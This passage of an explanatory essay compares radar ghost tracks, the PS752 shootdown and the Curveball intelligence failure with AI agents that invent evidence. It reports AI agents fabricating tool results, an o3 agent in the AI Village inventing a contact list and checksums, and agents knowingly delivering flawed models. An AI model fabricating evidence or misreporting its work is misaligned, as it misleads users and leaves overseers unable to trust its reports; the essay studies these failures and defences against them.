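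Ghost tracks and mislabelled aircraft need different remedies. Looking again at the same patch of sky may reveal that no object is there, which exposes a ghost track. If the track belongs to a mislabelled aircraft, further looks only strengthen it, because the object is real. The crew then needs evidence about what the object is, such as its speed, which nobody checked near Karbala.

In *An Informed Guess About Why Patriot Fired Upon Friendly Aircraft*, MIT physicist Theodore Postol proposed a mechanism that would link the two faults. He imagines two similar radars tracking one aircraft in the same operating mode. If radar A picks up an echo of radar B's pulse and treats it as its own, it measures the wrong delay and therefore the wrong distance. In Postol's example, the stray echo arrives 0.1 milliseconds late. Light travels 30 km in that time, and the radar halves that distance because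 an echo goes out and back, so it shows a second object 15 km beyond the aircraft. Because the beam points upwards, the object also appears higher. For certain altitudes and distances between the radars, the false object's height, speed and rate of descent closely match those of a short-range ballistic missile.

A crew that fired at this false track would send an interceptor, which carries its own radar, towards a real aircraft. Postol told MIT Technology Review, for *Preventing "Fratricide"* (2005), that two of the interceptors had made large course corrections to reach the jets. An Army report described by the Arms Control Association also says that interfering signals could have contributed to the loss of the American F/A-18. The Tornado's loss can be explained without interference, since its descent met the computer's criteria anyway. The question may never be settled for the F/A-18 because,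 according to Riggs's sources, none of the battalion's data recorders was working.

Stray signals certainly produced false targets in the 1991 Gulf War. The US Department of Defense later counted 20 of them, at which Patriots fired 22 or 24 missiles, depending on the report. Signals from radar aircraft, jamming pods and airport radars entered through the unshielded back of the Patriot radar, and flawed software processed them as targets. In the first days, the Patriots fired automatically. The units then switched to manual operation, which left the decision to fire to the operators, and technicians changed the software and covered the backs of the radars. The Department found no firing at false targets after 23 January. It credits the technical repairs, but the changes came too close together to tell from the record how much manual control contributed.

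People also gave evidence for missiles that did not exist. When Patriots at Dhahran fired at nothing on 18 January 1991, the battery got credit for the first successful Scud intercept, and one unit reported seeing a Scud heading south. Most reports did not correct the mistake until after the war.

### Nine missiles and 41,000 sorties

The case for automatic operation is that the missile defence worked. The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the Pentagon, called it "a substantial success". Patriots engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they defended. The Board counted eight of these engagements as successes, which other sensors had observed, and the ninth as a probable success. None of the missiles caused damage or killed anyone.

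The Board also described three shortfalls. The encrypted IFF system performed very poorly, as it had in many exercises. Patriot batteries, radar aircraft and Aegis ships did not reliably share and match their tracks, so a battery could be "very much alone". Patriot also operated largely automatically, and its crews were trained to trust it. This approach suits a heavy missile attack, but in Iraq about 60 Patriot units were operating while coalition aircraft flew 41,000 sorties, more than 4,000 for every enemy missile.

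With so few real missiles, even a very accurate classifier can produce mostly false alarms. Suppose that it recognises all nine missiles and misreads a fraction $p$ of the sorties as missiles. The share of its alarms that are false is then

$$\frac{41{,}000\,p}{9 + 41{,}000\,p}$$

| Sorties misread as missiles | False alarms | True alarms | Share of alarms that are false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.4 | 9 | 4% |
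| 1 in 10,000 | 4 | 9 | 31% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 41 | 9 | 82% |

In the last row, the system correctly identifies 99.9% of the aircraft, yet four in five alarms are false. For only 1% of alarms to be false, it would have to misidentify no more than one sortie in about 450,000. But if the enemy had fired 900 missiles instead of nine, an error rate of one in 1,000 would make only 4% of the alarms false. It could then be reasonable to run the same system on automatic, though not with only nine missiles.

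The calculation assumes that the system has one chance to misread each sortie and that these errors are independent. But a flight may pass several batteries, and the Board put the number of possible observations in the millions. The errors are also not independent, since aircraft that follow the same route down to the same base present the same profile. The calculation leaves out false tracks that appear with no aircraft nearby. It also treats every alarm as equally convincing, although a crew with time to spare can check a target's speed or ask another unit.

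By Hawley's count, two of the 11 engagements by American units (18%) hit friendly aircraft. This percentage understates how often the alarms were false, because it omits false alarms on which crews held their fire and, apparently, the missile launched at a target that did not exist.

The Board wanted operators to have more control, the IFF repaired, and safe corridors for returning aircraft. A corridor helps even if the classifier doesn't improve, because operators can rule out many aircraft as targets by position alone. Crowded skies remain dangerous, as in March 2026, when Kuwaiti air defences mistakenly shot down three American F-15Es during Iranian attacks with aircraft, missiles and drones. All the crews survived. CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) gave no cause for the mistake.

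### When an agent invents its evidence

An AI agent has the equivalent of a ghost track when it treats something as an observation that no tool, document or user supplied. The clearest example is the result of a tool that never ran. *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (2026) examined the wrong answers of 13 models and found fabricated tool use in 0% to 42.5% of them, depending on the model. In 469 of the proprietary models' wrong runs, no tool ran. In 462 of these, the model wrote its tool request and its final answer together. The surrounding software accepted the answer and ended the run before the tool could start, so the answer gave a result that the model had predicted. As in Postol's hypothesis, the ghost came from the interaction of two working parts. One Qwen model called its tools in 61% of runs with this software and in 93.5% with a different interface.

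Agents also invent evidence when a tool runs but fails. In *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026) gave four models tasks with real files, databases and a local web server, and made one tool fail in each of 2,100 runs. Depending on the model, 6% to 26% of runs ended in a wrong or unsupported answer stated as fact. This rate varied more with the type of failure than with the model. It was 38% when a tool returned incomplete but plausible data, and 15% when the system denied access to a file. The models were Llama 3.1 in two sizes, DeepSeek-V4 and Claude Haiku 4.5, so the strongest current models may do better.

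This measure combines the two faults that Patriot crews faced. In one run, the tool returned half the rows of a sales table, and the agent reported total revenue of $32,000, when the full table came to $48,750. The agent added up real figures but mislabelled partial data as complete, much as Patriot labelled a real aircraft as a missile. Reporting an account balance that appears in no tool output is the other fault, similar to Patriot showing a track for a missile that did not exist.

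Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026), in *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, tested a case closer to a track with no missile behind it. They asked for values, such as an account balance, that only one tool could supply, and made sure the tool returned nothing usable. Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a dishonest answer 14.1% of the time, nearly always by inventing a value and occasionally by blaming a policy that did not exist. The rate was zero when the tool reported an error and 45.3% when it reported success but had blacked out the value.

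Kaynar and colleagues found that agents still fabricated after plain refusals, perhaps because their tasks took several steps and gave them other data to build an answer from. But both experiments suggest that an agent is most likely to invent evidence when a failure looks like a success.

Invented evidence can also get into human records. freeCodeCamp's *That's Embarrassing* (2026) cites Damien Charlotin's database of court cases in which a judge has written that someone submitted fabricated or inaccurate AI-generated material. The database held 1,633 cases in late June 2026, up from about 700 in January. This count does not measure how often AI models make errors, because it includes only cases that somebody caught and would rise with AI use even if the models' error rate stayed the same.

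### What happens once the invention is in memory

The AI Village is a public experiment in which several AI agents pursue shared goals for weeks. In 2025, while they were organising an event, OpenAI's model o3 invented a list of 93 contacts. The other agents tended to take such claims at face value and write them into their memories as facts, according to AI Village's *The Story of the World's First AI-Organized Event*. AI Digest, which runs the experiment, recorded that they spent hours searching an online drive for the file and that o3 reported checksums (digital fingerprints) for files that were not there. Several users told the agents that the list had never existed. AI Digest's *What did we learn from the AI Village in 2025?* reports that the episode took up eight hours. As at Dhahran in 1991, others had backed up the false report, although here their memories all came from o3's invention.

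*MemDoctor* (2026) tested how long such errors last by planting distorted records in an agent's memory under controlled conditions. By the end of the dialogue, 80% of the distortions were still there, and 97% of the wrong answers cited the false record. The distortions raised the failure rate by 68 percentage points when the memory held no other relevant evidence, but by only 10 when another record or image still supported the right answer.

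Contrary observations don't always remove a false record. *KEEPER* (2026) describes an agent in a simulated house whose memory wrongly recorded that a metal pot contained an unknown substance. The agent repeatedly saw that the pot was empty, but the claim stayed in its memory through several updates, then became vague and disappeared without being corrected. The memory also placed the agent in the wrong room, and after one update fixed this error, a later one brought it back. A tracker would have revised its estimate at each contrary observation. This example is only one run, chosen as an illustration.

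Sometimes the agent works out the right answer but still follows a false memory. In one example from *Beyond the Shadows of Plato's Cave* (2026), false memories had linked the word "Tuesday" with doubling a number. The agent recognised that the right answer to a sum was 61 but answered 122. Kawada and Kellis also saw their models adopt answers that the models had correctly rejected.

### Confirming and deleting a track

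The rule of three detections in five sweeps keeps out most ghosts that come from noise. After its first detection, a track needs at least two more in the next four sweeps. If noise produces a detection inside the gate on 1% of sweeps, the chance of this is

$$6(0.01)^2(0.99)^2 + 4(0.01)^3(0.99) + (0.01)^4 \approx 0.0006$$

or about one in 1,700. If the radar detects a real aircraft on 90% of sweeps, the rule confirms the aircraft 99.6% of the time. If the tracker deletes a track after three misses in a row, 97% of tracks that started from noise are gone three sweeps later, while the chance that the radar misses a real aircraft on any three given sweeps is one in 1,000.

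All this assumes that the noise changes from sweep to sweep. If interference puts a false echo in the expected place on 90% of sweeps, the tracker will confirm the false track as readily as it would a real aircraft's. Exposing the error then requires a different kind of sensor. In 2003, for example, Space Command confirmed that the track in the battery's log was spurious.

An agent's closest equivalent to another radar sweep is repeating the tool call, which agents seldom do. In 91% of the runs that Kaynar and colleagues examined with incomplete or malformed data, the agent repeated the faulty call at most once. Retrying often fixed a timeout in these experiments, but incomplete data came back just as incomplete, so the agent had to find the answer another way. The *MemDoctor* result also supports consulting a second source over checking the first one again.

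The practice of recording misses carries over better to AI agents. A tracker records when a sweep finds nothing, but an agent that receives an empty result marked "ok" may have no instructions for handling it. Sethi and colleagues checked nine widely used agent frameworks and found that none specified what the model should do when a tool fails. When they added one sentence to the prompt requiring the model to state whether the retrieval was OK or FAILED before answering, dishonest answers fell from 14.1% to 0.87%.

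Radar software can delete a track that has not been updated for a set time, because the radar keeps sweeping the same sky and an aircraft that stops appearing has probably gone. The same rule would not suit an AI agent, which may read a bridge's weight limit once and have no reason to read it again. Deleting everything the agent had not recently seen would remove true facts along with invented ones. It makes more sense for the software to treat a claim as tentative until it has found the tool output the claim came from.

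Kaynar and colleagues built a partial version of this. Their program extracts the main values from an answer, flags the answer if none of them appears in any tool output, and recalculates totals from the retrieved rows. The program and a second model that monitored the run for errors together cut fabrication from 17.3% to 10.8% and raised correct answers from 45.6% to 56.3%. An earlier version only asked a model whether the answer was fabricated. Of its 118 rejections, 46 were of wrong answers and 39 were of correct ones.

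Checking where evidence came from requires the original outputs, which agents often discard to save space. In *Don't Lose the Thread* (2026), researchers altered facts in an agent's memory during tasks it otherwise completed successfully. While the agent still had the conversation history, it could notice the change but did not do so reliably. After it had cleared the history, it never recovered. The software would therefore have to log tool outputs outside the agent's context, where later steps could consult them.

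Such a log would have shown that no tool had returned the 93-person contact list. It would not have revealed the error in the $32,000 total, which is the correct sum of the rows the tool returned. To catch that error, the agent would have to know how many rows the table should contain.

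## Flight PS752, 2020: a radar with a constant error in direction

On 8 January 2020 an Iranian air-defence unit shot down Ukraine International Airlines Flight PS752 minutes after it took off from Tehran, killing all 176 people aboard. According to Iran's investigators, the unit's bearings had a systematic error of 105 degrees. An airliner coming from Tehran's international airport, southeast of the unit, therefore appeared to come from the southwest, the direction of Iraq. The object on the screen was real, as it was near Karbala in 2003.

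The published figures for the error differ slightly. Binnie (2020) reported 107 degrees, a figure taken from Iran's first factual report of July 2020. The airliner's false bearing on that report's map differs by four degrees from the one in its text. Iran's final report, of March 2021, gives the error as 105 degrees. The difference hardly affects what the operator would have seen.

### Forty-three seconds

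Much of what is known outside Iran comes from Global Affairs Canada's *The Downing of Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752* (2021). A Canadian forensic team wrote it with access to classified intelligence but not to the unit's recordings or crew.

At about 02:00 Tehran time, Iran fired around 22 ballistic missiles at two bases in Iraq that housed American troops. It expected a counterattack and had placed mobile missile units around the capital. One of them, a Russian-made Tor-M1 vehicle with its own radars and missiles, had arrived west of Tehran around midnight. The authorities kept the airspace open. Their only safeguard for departing flights was military approval of each one, and the military approved PS752.

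In Iran's account, the crew moved the vehicle 100 metres at 04:54 and failed to realign it. The unit stayed on standby until 06:07, and PS752 took off at 06:12. At 06:13:56 the operator classified it as a threat. Twenty-three seconds later he tried to report it to the command centre, but the message did not get through. He fired at 06:14:39 without the permission he needed, and fired again half a minute later. An Iranian general had said that the operator had 10 seconds to decide, but by this timeline 43 seconds passed between the classification and the first launch.

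### What Canada accepted and disputed

The forensic team accepted that the unit was probably misaligned and that the operator probably mistook the airliner for a hostile target. It found no sign that anyone had planned the attack and no evidence contradicting the claim that the operator fired without approval.

The team doubted that the short move had caused the error. The vehicle would have driven 100 metres under its own power, and such systems do not normally need realigning after that. An error would be more likely after a journey by trailer with the power off, because the operator then has to align the system to north, but the team could not confirm that this had happened. It also found it implausible that a unit on the highest alert had spent over an hour on standby.

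Nine flights left the airport before PS752 that night, the last at 05:39. If Iran's times are right, PS752 was the first departure the unit could have seen after the move. But if the unit was working throughout, at least four earlier airliners, and perhaps all nine, would have appeared in the wrong direction. The command centre should have noticed, because the directions it had for these flights would not have matched the unit's. The Canadians therefore rejected an explanation that blamed the operator alone.

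They could not confirm that he had ever tried to call the command centre. If the link did fail, they thought overload was a more likely cause than jamming. But an overloaded network should have affected other units too, and Iran did not report problems at other units.

The misalignment also doesn't fully explain the mistake. It would not have changed the aircraft's apparent speed or climb, either of which might have distinguished an airliner from a cruise missile. But the team did not know how precisely the display showed altitude, and the unit's Russian IFF equipment may have been unable to query a civil aircraft. With little other evidence, the operator may have relied heavily on direction.

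Iran's investigators treated the military's conduct as outside their remit, and Iranian officials had denied for three days that a missile hit the aircraft. The Transportation Safety Board of Canada, in its *Release of Iran’s final safety investigation report into the downing of PS752* (2021), called the misalignment scenario plausible but noted that Iran had provided no evidence for it, and that assessment is still fair.

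### Why a thousand readings do not help

Every direction reading contains the true direction, a constant offset $b$ and a random error that changes each time. If the random error has standard deviation $\sigma$, the average of $n$ readings of a stationary object is

$$\text{average} = \text{true direction} + b \pm \frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{n}}$$

Suppose that $\sigma$ is 0.1 degrees. After a thousand readings, the random part has shrunk to 0.003 degrees, or about half a metre sideways at a distance of 10 km. The offset has not shrunk at all. It moves an object at distance $r$ along a circle around the radar, and the straight-line displacement is

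$$2r\sin(b/2) = 2 \times 10 \times \sin(52.5°) \approx 15.9 \text{ km}$$

With a direction error of 107 degrees, the radar would report a position that is precise to within half a metre but 16.1 km from the object.

Checking the track against itself doesn't reveal the error either. The error rotates the whole picture around the radar, which leaves every speed, distance and turn unchanged, and an approaching aircraft still appears to approach. Each new detection falls where the tracker predicts, so the conflict scores average about 1, as they should.

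### One aircraft, two tracks

A second, correctly aligned radar would expose the problem, though at first it might only add confusion. If each radar has a stated error of 0.3 km, two reports 15.9 km apart score about 1,400 on the conflict test, against a usual limit of about 6.6. The tracker therefore treats them as two aircraft and opens a track for each. One track is a ghost, but it receives a real echo at every sweep, so the rules for deleting tracks never remove it.

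Small offsets can be more troublesome than large ones. An offset of one degree displaces an aircraft by 0.17 km at 10 km from the radar and by 1.7 km at 100 km. If one of two radars had this offset, their tracks would match for the near aircraft, but the distant one would appear as two aircraft.

Engineers correct such offsets by a procedure called registration. They need objects whose position they know from elsewhere, such as a transponder at a surveyed point or an airliner that broadcasts its satellite position. For each one they subtract the true direction from the measured direction, and the average of the differences estimates the offset:

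$$\hat{b} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(\text{measured}_i - \text{true}_i)$$

Averaging now works because the engineers want to find the constant part of the error. One departing airliner would have been enough to measure the Tor-M1's offset to within about 0.1 degrees, and nine would have been enough to measure it to within 0.03 degrees. The system then subtracts the offset from every later reading.

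The method works only if the system knows which echo belongs to which known object, and an offset of 105 degrees could easily cause it to match an echo to the wrong flight. Take-off times would help it match them correctly. One object also isn't enough to tell whether the radar's orientation or its recorded position is wrong, since either error can produce the same discrepancy. Objects in several directions are enough, because a wrong position shifts them all by the same amount in the same direction, while a wrong orientation moves each of them differently. Comparing two radars that stand side by side won't reveal an offset they share.

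### Tools that repeat the same mistake

Suppose the road authority's database stores weight limits in American short tons but labels them as tonnes. It would return 48.5 for the bridge with the 44-tonne limit every time the agent asked.

Laboratory robots also have errors of this kind. *Semantic Representation for Agentic Self-Play in Automated Laboratories* (2026) describes an eight-channel pipette in which repeated mixing raised the readings of channels 1 to 7 by 40.6%, because a film of liquid stayed on the inner walls. Channel 8 then looked defective, and a rule that rejects whichever sensor disagrees with the others would have rejected it wrongly. Repeating the procedure couldn't fix this, but varying the conditions one at a time revealed the cause.

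There is little direct evidence on whether agents notice a constant error. *Unmodeled states and uncertain action outcomes in agentic scanning tunneling microscopy* (2026) cites a quantum-sensing experiment in which an agent could miss how a leftover calibration offset affected the next measurement. It also cites a call for a benchmark on this problem. Agents may be improving quickly at noticing such errors. In *Agentic AI for Scientific Reasoning in Autonomous Quantum Sensing Experiments* (2026), successive model versions did substantially better on a benchmark built around the same type of measurement.

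Experiments with false tool outputs come close to this case. *Tools Fail* (2024) tested models with a calculator that silently returned wrong results. *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (Kraishan, 2026) ran six models through 1,920 trials of tasks such as booking travel and managing files. The agents treated a result as a problem in 91.3% of trials when the tool returned an error message, and in 58.8% when it returned a plausible wrong value. They also did so in 26.8% of trials in which no result had been tampered with, so the 58.8% figure overstates how often they caught the fault. Reasoning models noticed faults less often than their ordinary counterparts, and an instruction to check each result made no difference. Each fault occurred only once, so a second call could have exposed it, but repeating a call would not expose a constant error.

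In experiments by Yang and colleagues, the researchers chose one wrong answer per question and inserted it into whatever the agent found, so the error was constant. Telling six models to verify conflicting results with more tool calls lowered the share of runs that adopted the false answer only from 75.4% to 70.0%, because the extra searches mostly returned the same error.

The researchers altered the code executor so that it multiplied or divided every number a program printed by a factor of between 1.01 and 2, and reversed the sign in half the problems. An agent could have exposed this by printing the number 2. Six models adopted the false outputs in 40.2% of runs when the tool returned them and in 1.8% when the user supplied them, though the two set-ups also differed in other ways. Simple classifiers trained on the internal activations of three models told false outputs from true ones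 almost perfectly, so the information needed to catch the error was often present inside the model.

Agents can also overlook a systematic error in their own work. In *LLM Agents as Suppliers of Physical System Models* (2026), agents built simulations and fitted them to measurements. A good fit leaves errors about as large as the measurement noise. In 40 failed runs the errors were typically 3.6 times the noise, so the simulation was consistently wrong somewhere. Thirty-nine of the agents' reports listed these errors, and in 38 the agent's own figures exceeded the acceptable limit. Some agents didn't compare their errors with the limit or misjudged the comparison, but at least as many compared them correctly and delivered the model anyway.

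### Confidence with search and with code

Even if agents seldom detect a faulty source, they might state lower confidence when they are wrong, which would warn the user. Xuan and colleagues tested how tools affect stated confidence in one small model, Qwen2.5-3B. They tested it without tools, with a tool and instructions for using it, and after reinforcement learning with the tool. They compared its confidence on questions it got wrong in all three set-ups, so that differences in difficulty would not distort the result. The table gives that confidence, with the share of all questions answered correctly in brackets.

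| Questions and tool | No tool | Tool with instructions | Tool after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, web search | 0.859 (18.7%) | 0.911 (22.4%) | 0.967 (27.4%) |
| AIME 2024, running code | 0.968 (12.2%) | 0.915 (4.4%) | 0.868 (18.2%) |
| MATH-500, running code | 0.971 (63.4%) | 0.913 (48.6%) | 0.890 (77.0%) |

HotpotQA consists of factual questions, and the other two sets are mathematics problems. Search again raised confidence in wrong answers, and code lowered it.

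Part of the contrast may come from the subjects, which differed between the two tools. Code with instructions alone also made the model much worse at mathematics, which may be why its confidence dropped. Even the lowest confidence, 0.868, is extreme overconfidence for answers that were all wrong.

Later work also suggests that the effect of search depends on the subject. In *TimeSeek* (2026), a study of forecasting agents, search consistently helped with economics and sport but was often neutral or harmful in politics and science. *TimeSeek* also cites a 2025 study in which search improved calibration on general questions. Models were also overconfident in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026). After finishing its tasks, a Gemini model predicted that it had succeeded in 77% of cases, but it had succeeded in only 22%. Asking models to look for bugs in the work tended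 to give the best estimates, though these were still too high.

Xuan and colleagues reduced the problem by rewarding calibration during training. A simple reward gives one point for a correct answer and subtracts the squared gap between the stated confidence $q$ and the result. With $q = 0$, a right answer and a wrong one then both earn zero, so the model can safely fail by giving wrong answers with no confidence. On one set of factual questions this cut the calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy, from 0.610 to 0.027, but correct answers fell from 34.8% to 21.2%. Their own reward keeps the two cases apart:

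$$R = \begin{cases} 1 + \beta_1\left(1-(1-q)^2\right) & \text{if the answer is right} \\ -\beta_2\, q^2 & \text{if it is wrong} \end{cases}$$

A right answer now always earns at least 1, and a wrong one at most 0. The calibration error fell to 0.192, and accuracy rose slightly, to 36.6%. But training fits the model's confidence to how reliable its tools were at the time. If a search tool later developed a constant error, this method would not lower the model's confidence.

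### Asking about known cases first

Registration suggests testing a tool on cases with known answers before relying on it for an unknown one. The haulage firm's agent could look up a bridge whose limit the firm has already confirmed. If the database returned 48.5 for a 44-tonne bridge, the agent would know that something was wrong and could guess at the units. Kaynar and colleagues found that fabrication begins when an agent accepts faulty data the first time it sees it, which is a reason to run the test beforehand.

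The number of test questions an agent needs to catch a faulty tool depends on how often the tool is wrong. If the tool gives false answers to a fraction $p$ of questions, the chance that $m$ random test questions all miss the fault is $(1-p)^m$. If every answer is wrong, one question is enough. For a 95% chance of catching the fault, the agent needs 29 questions if one answer in ten is wrong and 299 if one in a hundred is.

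*ProbeID* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of this kind for tools that agents pick from public registries, where an impostor can copy a trusted tool's description. A program records the trusted tool's answers to a bank of test inputs. Before later use, it sends the tool a secret random selection of these inputs and rejects the tool if its answers, ignoring details such as timestamps, differ too much from the recorded ones. When the program used 32 test inputs and required exact matches, it accepted 0.6% of the replaced tools whose changes the bank could reveal. Two other replaced tools, whose changes did not affect the answers to any input in the bank, passed every time. In a trial with a working agent, the number of tasks that received false data fell from 15 of 16 to 9.

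Tools also need retesting. Over eleven weeks, 7 of 59 real tools began to answer differently, although their version numbers had not changed.

This program only detects changes from the recorded answers, so it would pass a tool that was already wrong when they were recorded. The known answers have to come from a source that does not share the tool's error. Checking the Tor-M1's tracks against the position of the runway would have revealed the offset at the first departure, but checking them against its own earlier tracks would not have, because those had the same offset.

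## Iraqi weapons intelligence, 2002: one source counted many times

In 2002, American intelligence agencies were merging reports from informants, documents and satellite pictures, rather than radar returns as in the air-defence cases. Their work on Iraq is a well-documented example of overconfidence through double counting, which means treating reports that share an origin or an error as if they were independent. That October, the agencies declared with "high confidence" that Iraq had biological weapons. They based this judgment largely on a belief that Iraq was making them in mobile plants. Nearly all the evidence for these plants came from one Iraqi informant, codenamed Curveball, who had invented his story.

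In 2005, a presidential commission with access to the classified files reported on how this happened. By then, post-war investigators had found no mobile weapons plants and concluded that Iraq had probably destroyed the last of its biological agents in 1991 or 1992.

### Almost a hundred reports from one man

Curveball was an engineer who left Iraq in 1999 and told his story to a foreign intelligence service, which would not let the Americans question him. The service passed its notes to the Defense HUMINT Service, the Pentagon's agency for human sources, which sent out almost 100 reports from him between January 2000 and September 2001. The agency saw itself as a conduit and left analysts to judge whether he was truthful, but they could check only whether his story was consistent and technically plausible.

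The wording hardened while the source stayed the same. In December 2000, an intelligence report attributed the claim to "a single source" and said that nobody could confirm it. By October 2001, CIA analysts judged that Iraq was still producing at least three biological agents. The October 2002 estimate attributed the mobile plants to several sources, which was literally true:

| Source | Reports on mobile plants | What became of them |
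|---|---|---|
| Curveball | Almost 100 | The CIA declared them fabricated in May 2004 |
| A second asylum seeker | 1 | He contradicted it in October 2003 |
| A source linked to the Iraqi National Congress, an exile group | 1 | Defense HUMINT declared him a fabricator in May 2002 |
| A fourth source | 1 | It also proved unsound, for reasons that remain classified |

The third source's report should have gone out of use five months before the estimate. Defense HUMINT had circulated a warning about the source but had neither withdrawn his report nor attached the warning to it, so analysts had to remember which report the warning concerned. By July 2002 they were using the report again.

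The claim that Iraq had tried to buy uranium from Niger had a similar weakness. It rested mainly on three reports from one foreign service, and the CIA later traced them to a single set of forged documents. One of the documents dated a meeting to "Wednesday, July 7, 2000", but July 7 was a Friday that year.

### What passed for corroboration

CIA analysts looked for confirmation of Curveball's story. A December 2002 memorandum cited his technical detail, satellite pictures of buildings he had described, documents about mobile fermentation that UN inspectors had found, American contractors' confirmation that the design would work, and the second asylum seeker's report. A CIA officer who dealt with the foreign service objected that the pictures showed only that he had been to those places. She also suspected that he had taken some of his information from public sources.

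Her objection was sound because evidence supports a claim only to the extent that it is more likely if the claim is true than if it is false. An engineer who knew a site could describe its buildings correctly whether or not they housed a weapons plant, so a correct description was weak evidence of weapons.

In 2001, some of the pictures contradicted him by showing a wall across the path his trailers supposedly used. Analysts set this aside, speculating that Iraq had put up a temporary structure to deceive satellites. When pictures of another site showed no mobile plant, they assumed that Iraq was hiding it. A test for conflicting evidence is useless if failed searches count in favour of the claim, as they did in one CIA memorandum, which took years of fruitless searches by UN inspectors as a sign that the plants were well hidden.

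In April 2002, a second foreign service wrote that some of Curveball's behaviour was typical of fabricators, although it was inclined to believe much of what he said. That autumn, a representative of the service questioning him told a CIA division chief that Curveball might be a fabricator. The division chief thought this was "no big deal" because he assumed that other evidence supported the claim. The CIA's head of operations did not recall knowing how much the claim depended on Curveball. People with reason to doubt him could therefore think that the conclusion would stand without him.

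The division chief said he later warned the CIA's two most senior officials, but both denied that he had. On 5 February 2003, Secretary of State Colin Powell presented the claim about the mobile plants to the UN Security Council. Nobody had told him of the doubts.

Double counting explains the confidence of these officials better than it explains the confidence of the specialists, who knew how much of the evidence came from Curveball and believed him anyway. The commission mostly blamed a prior assumption that Iraq had kept its weapons. But it also found that frequent short reports to the president made claims seem confirmed, even when the reports all came from one source.

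### What ten reports are worth

Suppose that $N$ reports estimate the same quantity, each with an error of $\sigma$, and that the errors of any two have a correlation of $r$. The correlation is 0 if the errors are independent and 1 if they are always the same. Each report's error then has a part that all the reports share, with variance $r\sigma^2$, and a part of its own, with variance $(1-r)\sigma^2$. Averaging shrinks only the second part:

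$$\text{variance of the average} = r\sigma^2 + \frac{(1-r)\sigma^2}{N} = \sigma^2\,\frac{1+(N-1)r}{N}$$

If ten reports each have an error of 10, and their errors have a correlation of 0.5, their average has an error of $\sqrt{55}$, or 7.4. Assuming the reports are independent gives an error of only 3.2. With a hundred reports, the true error falls only to 7.1, while the error calculated by assuming independence falls to 1.0. However many reports arrive, the true error can't fall below $\sigma\sqrt{r}$, which is 7.07 here. The constant offset in the Tor-M1's bearings was a shared error of this kind.

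*Diversity Combining for Multi-Path LLM Reasoning* (2026) derives the same formula for yes-or-no votes and uses it to calculate how many independent votes would be equally precise:

$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{N}{1+(N-1)r}$$

The ten reports in the example are worth 1.8 independent ones. If the correlation is 1, any number of reports is worth one.

Double counting does even more harm when the question is whether something exists. Suppose the odds of Iraq having mobile plants are 1 to 10 before Curveball speaks, and a report like his is three times as likely if the plants exist as if they don't. One report raises the odds to 3 to 10, a probability of 23%. Ten independent reports would multiply the original odds by $3^{10}$, or 59,049, to about 5,900 to 1. But if all ten come from one man who is either truthful or lying throughout, the odds stay near 3 to 10. They rise a little if he never contradicts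 himself, because a liar might have done so by the tenth report.

### An estimate that returns to its sender

The same mistake can occur in a sensor network without anyone lying. Ship A tracks an aircraft with an error of 2 km and sends the estimate to ship B, which has no reading of its own. B sends it back as its own track. If A's software treats this as an independent estimate, the standard weighting formula reduces the calculated error from 2 km to 1.4 km. Each further exchange halves the variance again, and after ten rounds the calculated error is about 60 metres, although the true error is still 2 km.

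Real loops are harder to spot because an estimate may pass through several stations and mix with genuine readings. *Decentralized Multi-Robot Obstacle Detection and Tracking in a Maritime Scenario* (2026) lists other hidden links: shared starting estimates, overlapping observations and common models of how objects move.

The ordinary conflict test can make repeated evidence look like independent agreement. If two equally accurate estimates have errors with correlation $r$, their conflict score averages $1-r$ instead of the 1 expected for independent errors. An estimate compared with a returned copy of itself scores zero. Engineers should therefore be suspicious of scores that stay well below 1, as well as high ones.

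One remedy is to have only one unit report each track. Military data links commonly give this responsibility to the unit with the best data on an aircraft, and other units stay silent unless their own data become better. The other units' readings go unused, so the shared track is no better than the best single unit's. Gammelli and colleagues suggest that, where possible, stations exchange only what each new reading adds to the prediction, because these additions are closer to independent than complete estimates are.

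Covariance intersection, which Julier and Uhlmann introduced in 1997, is for cases where nobody knows how the errors are related. It combines two estimates $x_1$ and $x_2$, with stated variances $P_1$ and $P_2$, using a weight $\omega$ between 0 and 1:

$$\frac{1}{P} = \frac{\omega}{P_1} + \frac{1-\omega}{P_2}, \qquad x = P\left(\frac{\omega\,x_1}{P_1} + \frac{(1-\omega)\,x_2}{P_2}\right)$$

For positions in two or three dimensions, the variances become matrices. The system usually picks the $\omega$ that makes the result most precise. Unlike in the standard formula, the two weights add up to one, so two estimates can't count as more than one. If ship B returns A's own estimate, the formula gives $P = P_1$ for every $\omega$, so the copy adds no precision.

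*A Game-Theoretic Approach to Robust Fusion and Kalman Filtering Under Unknown Correlations* (2016) explains that covariance intersection never gives an error smaller than the true one, however its inputs are correlated. This guarantee holds only if the inputs' own errors are not understated. The method would have kept Curveball's hundredth report from adding confidence in the first, but it would not have revealed that the first was false.

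Covariance intersection is less precise than the standard formula. For the two radars with errors of 2 km and 1 km along a line, it can do no better than ignore the worse radar and report an error of 1 km, while the standard formula gives 0.89 km. Combining sources helps more when they have different strengths. If one radar has an error of 1 km north-south and 4 km east-west, and another has the reverse, covariance intersection gives 1.4 km in both directions and the standard formula gives 0.97 km. When the errors really are independent, the extra caution is unnecessary, and *State Estimation* (2026) counts this inability to use independent information as the method's drawback.

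### Comparing actual with claimed error

Engineers can find out whether a system is double counting by running it where they know the truth, such as in a simulation or with an aircraft that records its own position. They divide the actual squared error by the variance the system claimed:

$$\varepsilon = \frac{(x - x_{\text{true}})^2}{\sigma^2_{\text{claimed}}}$$

The average should be 1. For the ten reports above, it would be 55/10, or 5.5. Chance alone can't explain that, because over 50 independent trials, a system with bell-shaped errors that states its uncertainty accurately would average between 0.65 and 1.43 in 95% of cases. An average well below 1 means the system overstates its uncertainty. Covariance intersection would score 0.5 in the two-direction example if the radars' errors were independent.

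This test needs the truth, which for Iraq's weapons became available only after the invasion.

### Asking one model again, or asking several

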